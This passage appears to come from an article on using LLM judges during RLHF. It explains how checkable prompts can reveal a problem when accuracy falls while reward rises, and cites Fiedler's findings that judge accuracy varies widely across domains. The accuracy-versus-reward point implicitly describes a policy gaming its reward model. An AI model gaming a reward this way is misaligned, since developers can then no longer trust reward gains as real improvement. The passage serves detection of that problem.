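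When answers to a set of prompts can be checked reliably, the developer can compare candidates by accuracy, without the judge. If accuracy on these prompts falls during RLHF while the reward rises, that is objective evidence of a problem. For creative writing, advice and other open-ended prompts, the developer still needs a judge and a sample of human labels for the current policy's outputs.

Fiedler's results suggest that it is unsafe to assume the judge is as accurate on other prompts as it is on the checkable ones. Even within one benchmark, when Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of the smaller Gemma 3, its J was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology.
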